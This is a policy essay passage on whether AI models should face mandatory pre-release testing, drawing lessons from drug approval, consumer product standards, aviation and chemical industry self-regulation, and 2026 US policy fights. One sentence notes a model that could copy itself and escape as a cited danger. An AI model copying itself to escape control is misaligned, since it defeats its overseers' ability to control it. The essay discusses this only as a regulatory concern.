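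The third procedure, surveillance after sale, relies on doctors and companies reporting harm. It failed with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, which Merck argued was because the older drug protected the heart. In 2004 a trial of about 2,600 people found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo, and Merck withdrew it. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

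Doctors' reports could not easily reveal this, because many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. Depression is already common among teenagers, so a regulator that only collected complaints about chatbots could likewise miss a large increase. The FDA now also searches large databases of insurance claims for unusual patterns. It can do that because the claims show who took which drug, but medical records do not show who talks to a chatbot.

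### Testing the analogy with AI

Drug approval relies on several facts about drugs that may not be true of AI. The table compares a typical drug with a general-purpose model and a companion chatbot for teenagers.

| What approval relies on | Typical drug | General-purpose model | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | Yes | No | Yes |
| A measurable outcome | Yes | Only for one use at a time | Yes for dependence, not for slow effects |
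| A stable product | Yes | No | Only if the maker keeps it stable |
| An identifiable dose | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Harm that falls on the user | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |

Regulators approve a drug for the condition named on its label, so they know whom to include in the trial and what to measure. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, so the limit is not strict even for drugs. A companion chatbot also has a defined use, but a general-purpose model does not because it is "taskless".

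**Measurable outcome.** Researchers can already measure something close to dependence, but it is less clear what an AI companion should have to achieve. Under the 1962 standard, a maker that advertised its companion as reducing loneliness would have to prove that it does. A maker that promised only entertainment could reasonably be held to something like the 1938 standard, which would require it to show that the product was safe.

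Even before 1962, the FDA sometimes asked for proof that a drug was effective, not just safe. It did this when a manufacturer claimed that its drug treated a deadly disease that already had a good treatment, because a useless drug could keep patients from the good one. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that depressed teenagers use instead of seeing a therapist.

**Stable product.** Drug researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because every patient took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is much harder with AI systems because companies all along the supply chain can modify them. Drug development takes eight to twelve years, and a general-purpose model would be obsolete long before then. The maker of a companion chatbot could keep one version unchanged for a trial of a few months, but the model's developer would have to promise not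 to alter or retire the underlying model. The chatbot would still adapt to each user, so the trial would have to test its rules for adapting rather than one fixed personality.

**Identifiable dose.** A Phase I trial finds how much of a drug people can safely take. For a companion chatbot, the closest equivalent to a dose is time spent talking, which the maker can record and limit. Researchers can also vary how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship, as Kirk and colleagues did. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness or lonely people use the app more, researchers could limit some teenagers to 20 minutes a day and others to an hour. Time is a poor measure of dose for a general-purpose model, because a company could use the rules from a single answer to screen 10,000 job applicants.

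Drug trials are also harder to hide than AI experiments, a difference the table leaves out. The FDA knows when a company is testing a drug, because the company must register the drug before giving it to anyone, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI company can experiment on its own users without telling anyone, and could run five experiments and submit only the best one. A regulator could require AI companies to register every trial in advance, as US law now does for most drug trials.

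Most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it, who can weigh them against the benefits. Researchers can find these effects by examining the people in the trial. Thalidomide was an exception because it hurt children whose mothers had taken it. A companion chatbot likewise mainly affects its user, though parents and friends may suffer too.

The user of a general-purpose model and the person harmed by it are often different people. If a recruiter uses a model to reject qualified women, the women never chose the product and may not know it exists. A trial that enrolled only recruiters could find that they were satisfied, so researchers would also have to follow the applicants. Drug approval offers few methods for doing that, so New York's impact ratio is a better example to follow.

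## What product safety shows about voluntary standards and independent laboratories

An American company can sell most products, such as toasters, ladders and pushchairs, without first getting a regulator's approval, as it must for a new drug. It relies on voluntary standards, private laboratories and its own declarations before the sale, and faces lawsuits and recalls afterwards. Most proposals for AI also fall somewhere between trusting a company's promise and letting a regulator block a release. Product safety rules deal almost entirely with physical injury, so they offer no test for discrimination, privacy loss or dependence. But their history is good evidence on when companies follow standards that the law doesn't require.

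### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire insurers

In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the new and often dangerous wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional associations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and has written more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

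A company that wants the UL mark on its hair dryer pays the laboratory to test samples against a published standard. If the samples pass, the company may print the mark on the product. UL's inspectors then visit the factory from time to time to check that it still builds the dryer the same way.

No general federal law makes companies follow voluntary standards, but GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, gives several reasons why they do. Some retailers refuse to stock a product without a certification mark or other proof that it meets the standard. Courts generally accept failure to meet a voluntary standard as evidence that a product was defective or its maker negligent. Meeting the standard helps the maker's defence but usually isn't enough to win. Many building codes and federal workplace rules also require electrical equipment to be certified.

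The fire insurers supported Merrill because they paid for burnt houses, whoever was at fault. They could also see from claims which products started fires. AI has no close equivalent for most societal harms. If a companion chatbot makes a teenager dependent, her family's health insurer may pay for therapy, but its records won't mention the chatbot. The chatbot company's insurer pays only if the family sues and gets a judgment or settlement. Even then it may not pay, because since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims over generative AI from general business policies. Insurers that use this wording have no reason to test for the harms it excludes.

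Hiring is more promising because many employers already buy insurance against discrimination lawsuits, and their insurers could demand a bias test before covering the use of a résumé screener. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has been trying since 2025 to copy UL more directly by combining a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. But its customers are businesses, which mostly worry about leaks and expensive mistakes.

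It may be easier to find an AI equivalent for retailers than for insurers. When cheap hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, Amazon demanded proof of safety from sellers, and UL announced a test for the boards' electrical systems within months. In February 2016 federal officials warned that they could seize or recall boards that didn't meet its requirements. Apple and Google could similarly refuse to list a companion app without a laboratory's report on user dependence. Dependence is harder to recognise than a fire, though, so laboratories would first need an agreed way to measure it.

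### A regulator told to prefer voluntary standards

The hoverboard warning came from officials at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972 to oversee thousands of types of household products. Congress restrained the agency in 1981, and under the U.S. Code it now "shall rely upon voluntary consumer product safety standards" where they are good enough.

If makers have adopted and implemented a voluntary standard for some risk, the CPSC can write its own rule only if it finds one of two things, according to the U.S. Code:

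- following the voluntary standard is unlikely to eliminate the risk or adequately reduce it; or
- makers are unlikely to follow the standard in sufficient numbers, which the law calls "substantial compliance".

The agency must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary and in the public interest, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

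The CPSC often lacks the evidence to make these findings. Industry representatives and consumer groups told GAO that compliance with voluntary standards was generally high, reaching 90 percent for some, but they did not track it. The CPSC had not run a formal programme to test compliance since 2002. Experts thought compliance was lower for cheap goods, imports and products sold online. In 2012 about 25 CPSC staff were following work on 68 voluntary standards, which officials said was the most they could manage.

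Mandatory rules also usually take longer to write and revise than voluntary standards. A legal expert told GAO that a rule for cigarette lighters took ten years, and in 2012 the CPSC was still considering a rule on upholstered furniture fires that it had taken up in 1972.

Baby walkers are probably the best example of a voluntary standard that worked. Infants in these wheeled seats often fell down stairs. The CPSC began work on its own rule in 1994, and in 1997 the industry adopted a standard that required walkers to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to stop at the edge of a step. Injuries fell from 20,100 in 1995 to 8,800 in 1999, according to *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children*. Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues (2018) found in *Infant Walker-Related Injuries in the United States* that injuries were about 23 percent lower in the four years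 after a mandatory standard took effect in 2010 than in the four years before. Most of the improvement therefore came before the standard was compulsory, although parents may also have been using walkers less, and makers knew at the time that the CPSC might write its own rule.

The agency had less success with small, powerful magnets, which can perforate a child's intestines if the child swallows more than one. American cases peaked at over 3,000 in 2012, after the CPSC had begun to act against the magnets, and then fell by 13 percent a year until 2015, according to *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*. A rule limiting the magnets' size and strength took effect in 2014, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2016 because the CPSC had not adequately supported its findings, and the magnets returned to the market. *Esophagogastric Fistula*, a medical case report, cites a large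 children's hospital that saw more cases from 2017 to 2020. Injuries began to fall before the rule took effect, so the rule was not the only cause of the decline, but losing it probably did some harm.

A chatbot regulator under the 1981 test would have an even harder job. Suppose companion-app makers adopted a standard requiring apps to remind users to take a break after three hours. To replace it, the regulator would have to show that the reminder did not adequately reduce dependence, and the companies would own most of the relevant data. Congress could avoid this problem by making companies prove that their standard works before the regulator has to defer to it.

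### Compulsory standards for children's products

Congress partly reversed its policy after a wave of recalls in 2007. Companies recalled 25 million toys because of lead paint, small magnets or dangerous chemicals, and a million cribs whose sides could come loose and strangle infants, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2018).

The U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* made the voluntary toy standard mandatory and required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to write mandatory standards for cribs, walkers and other nursery products. It also limited lead in children's products and required makers to have many of these products tested by an outside laboratory that the CPSC recognises. The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates the same conflict of interest that licensed AI auditors would have.

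Recalls for lead fell sharply after 2007, to only four in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Product Safety Law Gets the Lead (and Other Things) Out*. The advocacy group also reports that officials stopped nearly three million units of unsafe products in a single quarter of 2012, which makes it less likely that recalls fell because officials were checking less. The figures still can't separate the effect of laboratory testing from the effects of stricter limits on lead and the caution that companies learned in 2007.

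The law was hardest on small makers, because a test costs about the same however many toys a company sells. A hypothetical $1,000 test adds one cent to the price of each toy in a run of 100,000, but $10 in a run of 100. In 2011 Congress let businesses with revenue of about $1 million or less skip some outside tests on products they make in small numbers. They must still meet the standards and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint. A similar exemption for AI should depend on the number of users rather than revenue, since a start-up that earns very little can give a companion app to a million teenagers.

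### The Rock 'n Play

A year after the law passed, the toy company Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play, a baby seat that rocked and held an infant at a 30-degree angle. The company sold it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians advised putting babies to sleep flat on their backs. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on thousands of company documents, describes what Fisher-Price did before the launch.

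Fisher-Price's internal safety committee warned three times that someone needed to research how infants were positioned in the seat. Nobody completed research showing that the angle was safe for sleep. The company consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician. It also had 62 infants try the sleeper at home and questioned their parents the next day. An executive told investigators that this was more testing than usual.

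A larger home trial would not have solved the problem. The committee linked the Rock 'n Play to more than 50 deaths among 4.7 million sold, or roughly one for every 94,000. At that rate, a trial would have needed about 280,000 infants for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one death, and that death might not have been caused by the product, since babies sometimes die in ordinary cribs too. A study of how infants breathe and move at that angle would have been more useful. The CPSC eventually hired a medical expert to study the danger, who concluded in 2019, nearly ten years after the launch, that inclined products were unsafe for sleep.

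The standards did not stop the Rock 'n Play either. When it went on sale, the mandatory standard for bassinets set no limit on the angle of the sleeping surface. In 2010 the CPSC proposed a limit of five degrees. Fisher-Price objected, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the new standard and suggested that the industry write a separate one. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote it. The voluntary standard, published in 2015, allowed an angle of up to 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's.

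Fisher-Price had received several warnings by then. Australian regulators objected in 2010, and in 2011 Canada refused to let the company market the product as a sleeper. Fisher-Price tested the name "Soother" on expectant mothers, found that it made them less interested in buying the product, and withdrew it from Canada. The company received its first report of a death in December 2012.

The CPSC had known of deaths and injuries since 2012 but first told Fisher-Price of its concern in February 2018. Federal law made it difficult for the agency to name a company's product in a public warning without the company's consent. In early 2019 the agency accidentally sent data on the deaths to the magazine Consumer Reports, which told Fisher-Price it was going to publish the data. Fisher-Price recalled the product within days, in April.

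CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper* gives the CPSC's count of more than 30 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. By June 2021, when the agency approved a rule requiring all infant sleep products to meet safety standards, inclined sleepers of all brands had been linked to nearly 100 deaths, according to Consumer Reports' *Letter to House Oversight Committee on Fisher-Price and the U.S. Product Safety* (2021). Congress banned sleepers with an angle of more than ten degrees in May 2022.

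A new kind of companion chatbot could fall outside a standard in much the same way. A law on chatbots could reduce this risk by applying the strictest relevant standard to any new product until the regulator writes a suitable one.

### Who certifies a car

Safety standards for cars are mandatory in the United States, but carmakers certify their own vehicles. No official approves a new model's crash safety before the model goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. In the European Union, a carmaker needs a certificate from a national authority before it can sell a new model, a system called type approval. The carmaker can choose which country to apply in, and approval there is valid throughout the union.

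The difference in road deaths between Europe and the United States is weak evidence about the effects of certification. Europe had about 46 road deaths per million people in 2023, compared with about 122 in the United States, but Americans drive further, and they also differ from Europeans in speed, drink-driving and the size of their vehicles.

A more careful comparison, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2015), looked at what happened in crashes. It found that cars built to European standards protected people better in front and side collisions, while those built to American standards protected them better in rollovers. Carmakers funded the research as part of an effort to have the EU and US accept each other's rules. The study compared the content of the standards and could not isolate the effect of who certifies the car. There is no good evidence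 that either system of certification saves more lives.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud suggests that approved products also need checks after they go on sale. Emissions are an exception to American self-certification, so both American and European officials had approved the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University found suspicious results in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. Since 2020, European countries have had to test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

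Under either system, a regulator could test a chatbot through ordinary accounts without telling the company, much as American officials buy cars from dealers.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve aircraft, but it has never had enough staff to do all the work itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. Such employees, paid by Boeing, did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

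The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that *Certified Safe* leaves out, a false reading triggered it repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible for safety and pilot training did not know this. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

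Congressional investigators also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39 percent reported undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and to review critical design features before delegating work on them. It also forbade managers to interfere.

An AI regulator would also have to delegate, because developers employ most of the people who understand their models. Boeing's record suggests that the regulator should keep control of the tests whose results could cost the company most. For example, a developer's staff could reasonably measure accuracy in Bengali, while the regulator or an evaluator it had chosen measured dependence. The developer would also need to tell the regulator about any change it made after testing began.

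### Responsible Care

Car and aircraft makers at least have to meet legal standards. The American chemical industry tried regulating itself with almost no penalties, and researchers measured the result.

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry steadily worsened, and in 1989 its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Nash, who studied codes of this kind, observes that they have appeared only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes called for companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled one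 for doing badly.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of product, then checked whether its actual emissions were higher or lower and how quickly it was improving.

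Members polluted more than comparable companies at the start, and they did not improve any faster. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but that difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to large reductions even though membership made no measurable difference.

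King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones, so a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. They acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully than others, and that the programme may have improved things they did not measure. Later research supports the second possibility. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members' plants had fewer industrial accidents, although their research on pollution was even less favourable to the programme than King and Lenox's. This difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

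By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, a scholar of self-regulation, considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It inspected its members' plants and twice gave its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered one shutdown. Nuclear companies also competed less with one another than AI developers do, so they lost less by being careful.

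### When voluntary standards worked

The table compares five of these cases.

| Case | Evidence of harm | Who could act against a maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL's electrical standards | Fires and insurance claims | Retailers, building inspectors, courts | Makers widely adopted them |
| Baby walkers | Hospital records | The CPSC, which was considering a rule | Injuries more than halved in four years |
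| Nuclear power | Inspections by the industry's institute | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Lower risk of accidents, according to Rees |
| Responsible Care | Public emissions data, but no comparison of members | In practice, nobody | No faster improvement |
| Rock 'n Play | Reports of deaths, mostly kept from the public | The CPSC, after a long procedure | Ten years on sale |

In the three successful cases, someone other than the maker could see whether the standard was working, and someone could penalize a maker that ignored it, though they did not have to do so often. Bernstein similarly argues that the power to recall companion bots would matter mostly because companies knew it existed. A standard is also more likely to work if failure hurts the maker, as a fire or an explosion does.

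Companion chatbots currently meet few of these conditions. Nobody collects results on user dependence for chatbots already on sale. A company may also earn more from a dependent user than from one who logs off, so its incentives are closer to a polluter's than to those of a factory owner who fears an explosion. Hiring tools meet more of the conditions, because rejected applicants can sue and anyone with the data can calculate an impact ratio.

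A voluntary standard for chatbots could still work if it specified a trial and a limit on dependence, independent laboratories published the results, and app stores removed products that failed. It would also need a regulator that could step in if companies ignored it. The CPSC shows that such a regulator can weaken. Its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) confirms that the agency had no quorum until September 2026, though its acting chairman says enforcement has reached record levels. Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) says the agency has lost staff and has stalled or withdrawn important safety rules. Companies have less reason to follow a voluntary standard if they doubt that the regulator will ever write a mandatory one.

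## Why companies resist mandatory testing, and why some ask for it

Fisher-Price helped write the standard that allowed its own sleeper, and AI companies are likewise trying to shape testing rules, most of which don't exist yet. In 2026 some of their leaders reportedly lobbied against even a voluntary review, while Microsoft asked for a law that would let officials stop a release. Free-market think tanks have made the fullest case against compulsory testing, but they mostly argued about hacking and other catastrophic risks. Some of their objections apply better than others to tests for bias or dependence.

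### Delay and cost

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* appeared in the newsletter of Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Its opening example is propranolol, the first of the heart drugs called beta blockers that the FDA approved. Approval came three years after Europeans could get the drug, and the FDA took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. A general-purpose model can help read medical scans, discover drugs and find security flaws, so delaying one could slow progress in many fields at once.

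According to the essay, models also often become obsolete within 10 to 15 months. If a model's successor still arrived on schedule, a 90-day review would take up 20 to 30 percent of that time, and a 30-day review 7 to 10 percent.

The comparison with drugs overstates the loss from delay, though. A patient waiting for propranolol had no beta blocker to take, but a hospital waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. It loses only the improvement, which may be large when models are advancing fast.

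Estimates of compliance costs are scarce and not very good. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, estimated that AB 1018 would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That bill concerned software that makes important decisions about people, so it dealt with societal harm more directly than SB 53 does. But Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), got the figure from four language models. A similar exercise, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, found that such models consistently predicted higher costs than official studies. It treated this as a sign that the official figures were too low, but the models' estimates may instead be too high.

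Even $6 million over ten years is only $600,000 a year, which is 0.12 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 60 percent for a start-up that earns $1 million. If each participant cost $200 to recruit and pay, a month-long trial of dependence with 3,000 people would cost another $600,000 before staff salaries.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, another AEI article, argues for relying on companies' own caution and on lawsuits. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking abilities through its own tests and held the model back without a mandate. Lawsuits, he argues, make companies pay for real injuries and show which designs cause them, and the results can lead to industry standards. Lawsuits work fairly well for a bank that knows it was hacked, but badly for a job applicant who never learns that a model ranked her lower because of her sex.

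### Advantage to the largest companies

Lyons also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford a licence much more easily than a start-up can, so licensing would leave fewer competitors. Those that remained would have to make their products more alike to meet the licensing requirements. The R Street Institute expects today's leaders to gain and open-source developers in particular to lose.

Some supporters of licensing share this worry. Gary Marcus raised it at the 2023 Senate hearing where he called for an agency, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the same hearing that very few companies could afford to train such models, which he thought would make a regulator's job easier.

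Legislators have answered the objection by exempting small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups have little reason to object. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics fear companies will structure their business to stay just below such a threshold.

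This answer works much less well for companion apps, because a company with little revenue can still have many young users. A public laboratory that tested small companies' products for free would protect both competition and users.

### Trade secrets and China

A company that submits a model for testing may have to reveal how it built the model, and an official who learns its methods may later work for a rival. A government office that stored several companies' unreleased models would also attract spies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objected that the June 2026 order left unclear how officials would choose the "trusted partners" that see new models early (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

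Disclosure laws partly deal with this by letting companies redact trade secrets, an option that Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* advises them to use carefully. The FDA has reviewed confidential drug formulas for decades under laws that forbid its staff to disclose them. Tests for societal harm usually require companies to share fewer secrets than tests for weapons risks. An evaluator can look for bias or emotional manipulation by talking to the chatbot, without seeing its weights. Conversation logs are more sensitive, but mainly because they contain users' private information.

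The argument about China has had more political influence. If American developers wait for officials while Chinese ones keep releasing models, the United States could lose customers and military advantages that it might not regain. Trump gave competition with China as his reason for cancelling an AI order in May 2026. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that.

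China already requires companies to test public chatbots before launch, including for discrimination and privacy, so an American bias test would not in itself put American companies at a disadvantage. A test required for sale in the United States would also apply to Chinese products. The objection about competition with China has more force against a long review of every frontier model, since the government might want the most capable ones for its own defence, than against a trial of a companion app, which would hardly affect the balance of power.

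### Free speech

Under the US Constitution's First Amendment, courts strongly disfavour "prior restraint", which means requiring government permission to publish. Adam Thierer of R Street argues that a licence for AI models could amount to prior restraint. In a Politico article reprinted by the advocacy group Encode, he accepts that officials could probably avoid the problem when testing some kinds of safety, but says they might eventually run into it. The White House argued similarly in June 2026 that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech".

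Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and a federal judge declined to decide at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. If higher courts decide that they are, an "FDA for AI" would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before they were shown only if the censor acted quickly and bore the burden of proof in court, whereas drug approval puts that burden on the company.

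A law that required testing but gave the government no power to block a release would avoid the problem of prior restraint, but it might compel speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required companies to assess, before launching an online service, whether it could expose children to harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions about speech. A law that required a chatbot's maker to measure how many hours teenagers spend talking to it would be easier to defend than one that required the maker to judge whether its replies were harmful.

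The objection that officials could misuse mandatory testing is stronger for societal harms than for hacking, because tests for bias and manipulation judge what a model says. A hacking test checks whether it can break into a computer. The party in office would have views on which answers were biased. Londoño feared that even the voluntary order could let the government "weaponize" its discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Precise tests and appeals to a court would reduce the risk of misuse but not remove it.

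### The retreat of May and June 2026

Companies that object to mandatory testing faced a real proposal for it in May 2026. After Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the White House began considering an order on frontier models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models that create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Within a month the government settled for a much weaker scheme.

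| Date in 2026 | Kind of review | Time before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Proof of safety before release | Not stated | The White House chief of staff rebuked Hassett |
| 21 May | Voluntary testing | Up to 90 days | Trump cancelled the signing |
| 2 June | Voluntary testing | Up to 30 days | Trump signed |

Compulsory approval was dropped first. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Free-market think tanks and advisers close to the industry also objected. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that by 21 May the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The well-known phone calls to Trump therefore cannot explain why review became voluntary,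 because they concerned whether to have even a voluntary review.

The best evidence about those calls concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. One official told Lawfare that Sacks phoned the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Kahn reports that Sacks had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose it. Sacks apparently told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

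The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that they helped persuade the White House to call off the order. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only after the decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026). The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order.

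Sacks accepted the version that Trump signed in June. According to *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, an article from the conservative outlet NewsBusters, he called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. His view undermines the claim that any review must slow companies down.

In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87 percent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also urged the president to require approval of AI models.

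The government soon restricted releases anyway. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere, and weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). Both restrictions had eased by 9 July. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the policy looked like licensing without a law. A developer could reasonably prefer a published approval rule to such restrictions. But the restrictions came from worries about hacking, so they involved no testing for societal harm.

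### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

Industry had already helped defeat a stricter law in California. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, assess the model's risks and submit a statement of compliance before release. From 2026 they would also have needed to hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024.

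OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some critics argued that the bill would concentrate power in the largest companies, although smaller ones would rarely have met its thresholds. Elon Musk supported it. By May 2026, he and OpenAI had reportedly swapped sides on government review, so a company's position on one proposal does not reliably predict its position on the next.

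Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. His criticism is a good one for societal harms, since a small model can power a harmful companion app. But the bill wouldn't have required tests for such harms even in large models, because it covered only mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and harms of similar severity.

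Its successor, SB 53, became milder as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that matched companies' existing practice became law.

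Developers have meanwhile spent more on politics. Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Görgen. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began with more than $100 million to support candidates in the 2026 elections who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so the increase in spending doesn't mean that all developers oppose regulation.

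Many companies mainly want to replace state laws with a single federal one. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1 in July 2025. Trump threatened in December to withhold federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration disliked, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them, as Insurance Journal reported. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the June draft that would have stopped states from requiring tests before release.

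A company with customers in all fifty states can fairly complain if each state requires a different test. A single federal test would solve that problem, but the draft contained none for societal harm. Opponents of overriding state laws gathered more than 3,800 signatures in Massachusetts to pressure Lori Trahan, and Encode's co-director warned that freezing the state's protections would leave children and workers more exposed.

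Companies put similar pressure on the EU. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked it to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including its bias tests.

### The companies that ask for rules

Altman's testimony in May 2023 is the best-known request for regulation. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "a great analogy". His example of a dangerous model was one that could copy itself and escape, which has little to do with bias or dependence. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

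Microsoft has been more consistent. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency and for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure (Treasury & Risk, *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency to regulate AI*, 2023). That September, he told senators that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's licensing framework was "a strong and positive step" (Smith, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, 2023). He repeated the request on 8 December 2026, about ten weeks after Microsoft had declined to sign the voluntary accord at the White House.

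In a speech that day, Smith compared his proposed agency to the FDA, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). The government would test the most advanced models before release and could halt any it judged too dangerous. He wants Congress to pass the law in the first half of 2027, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026).

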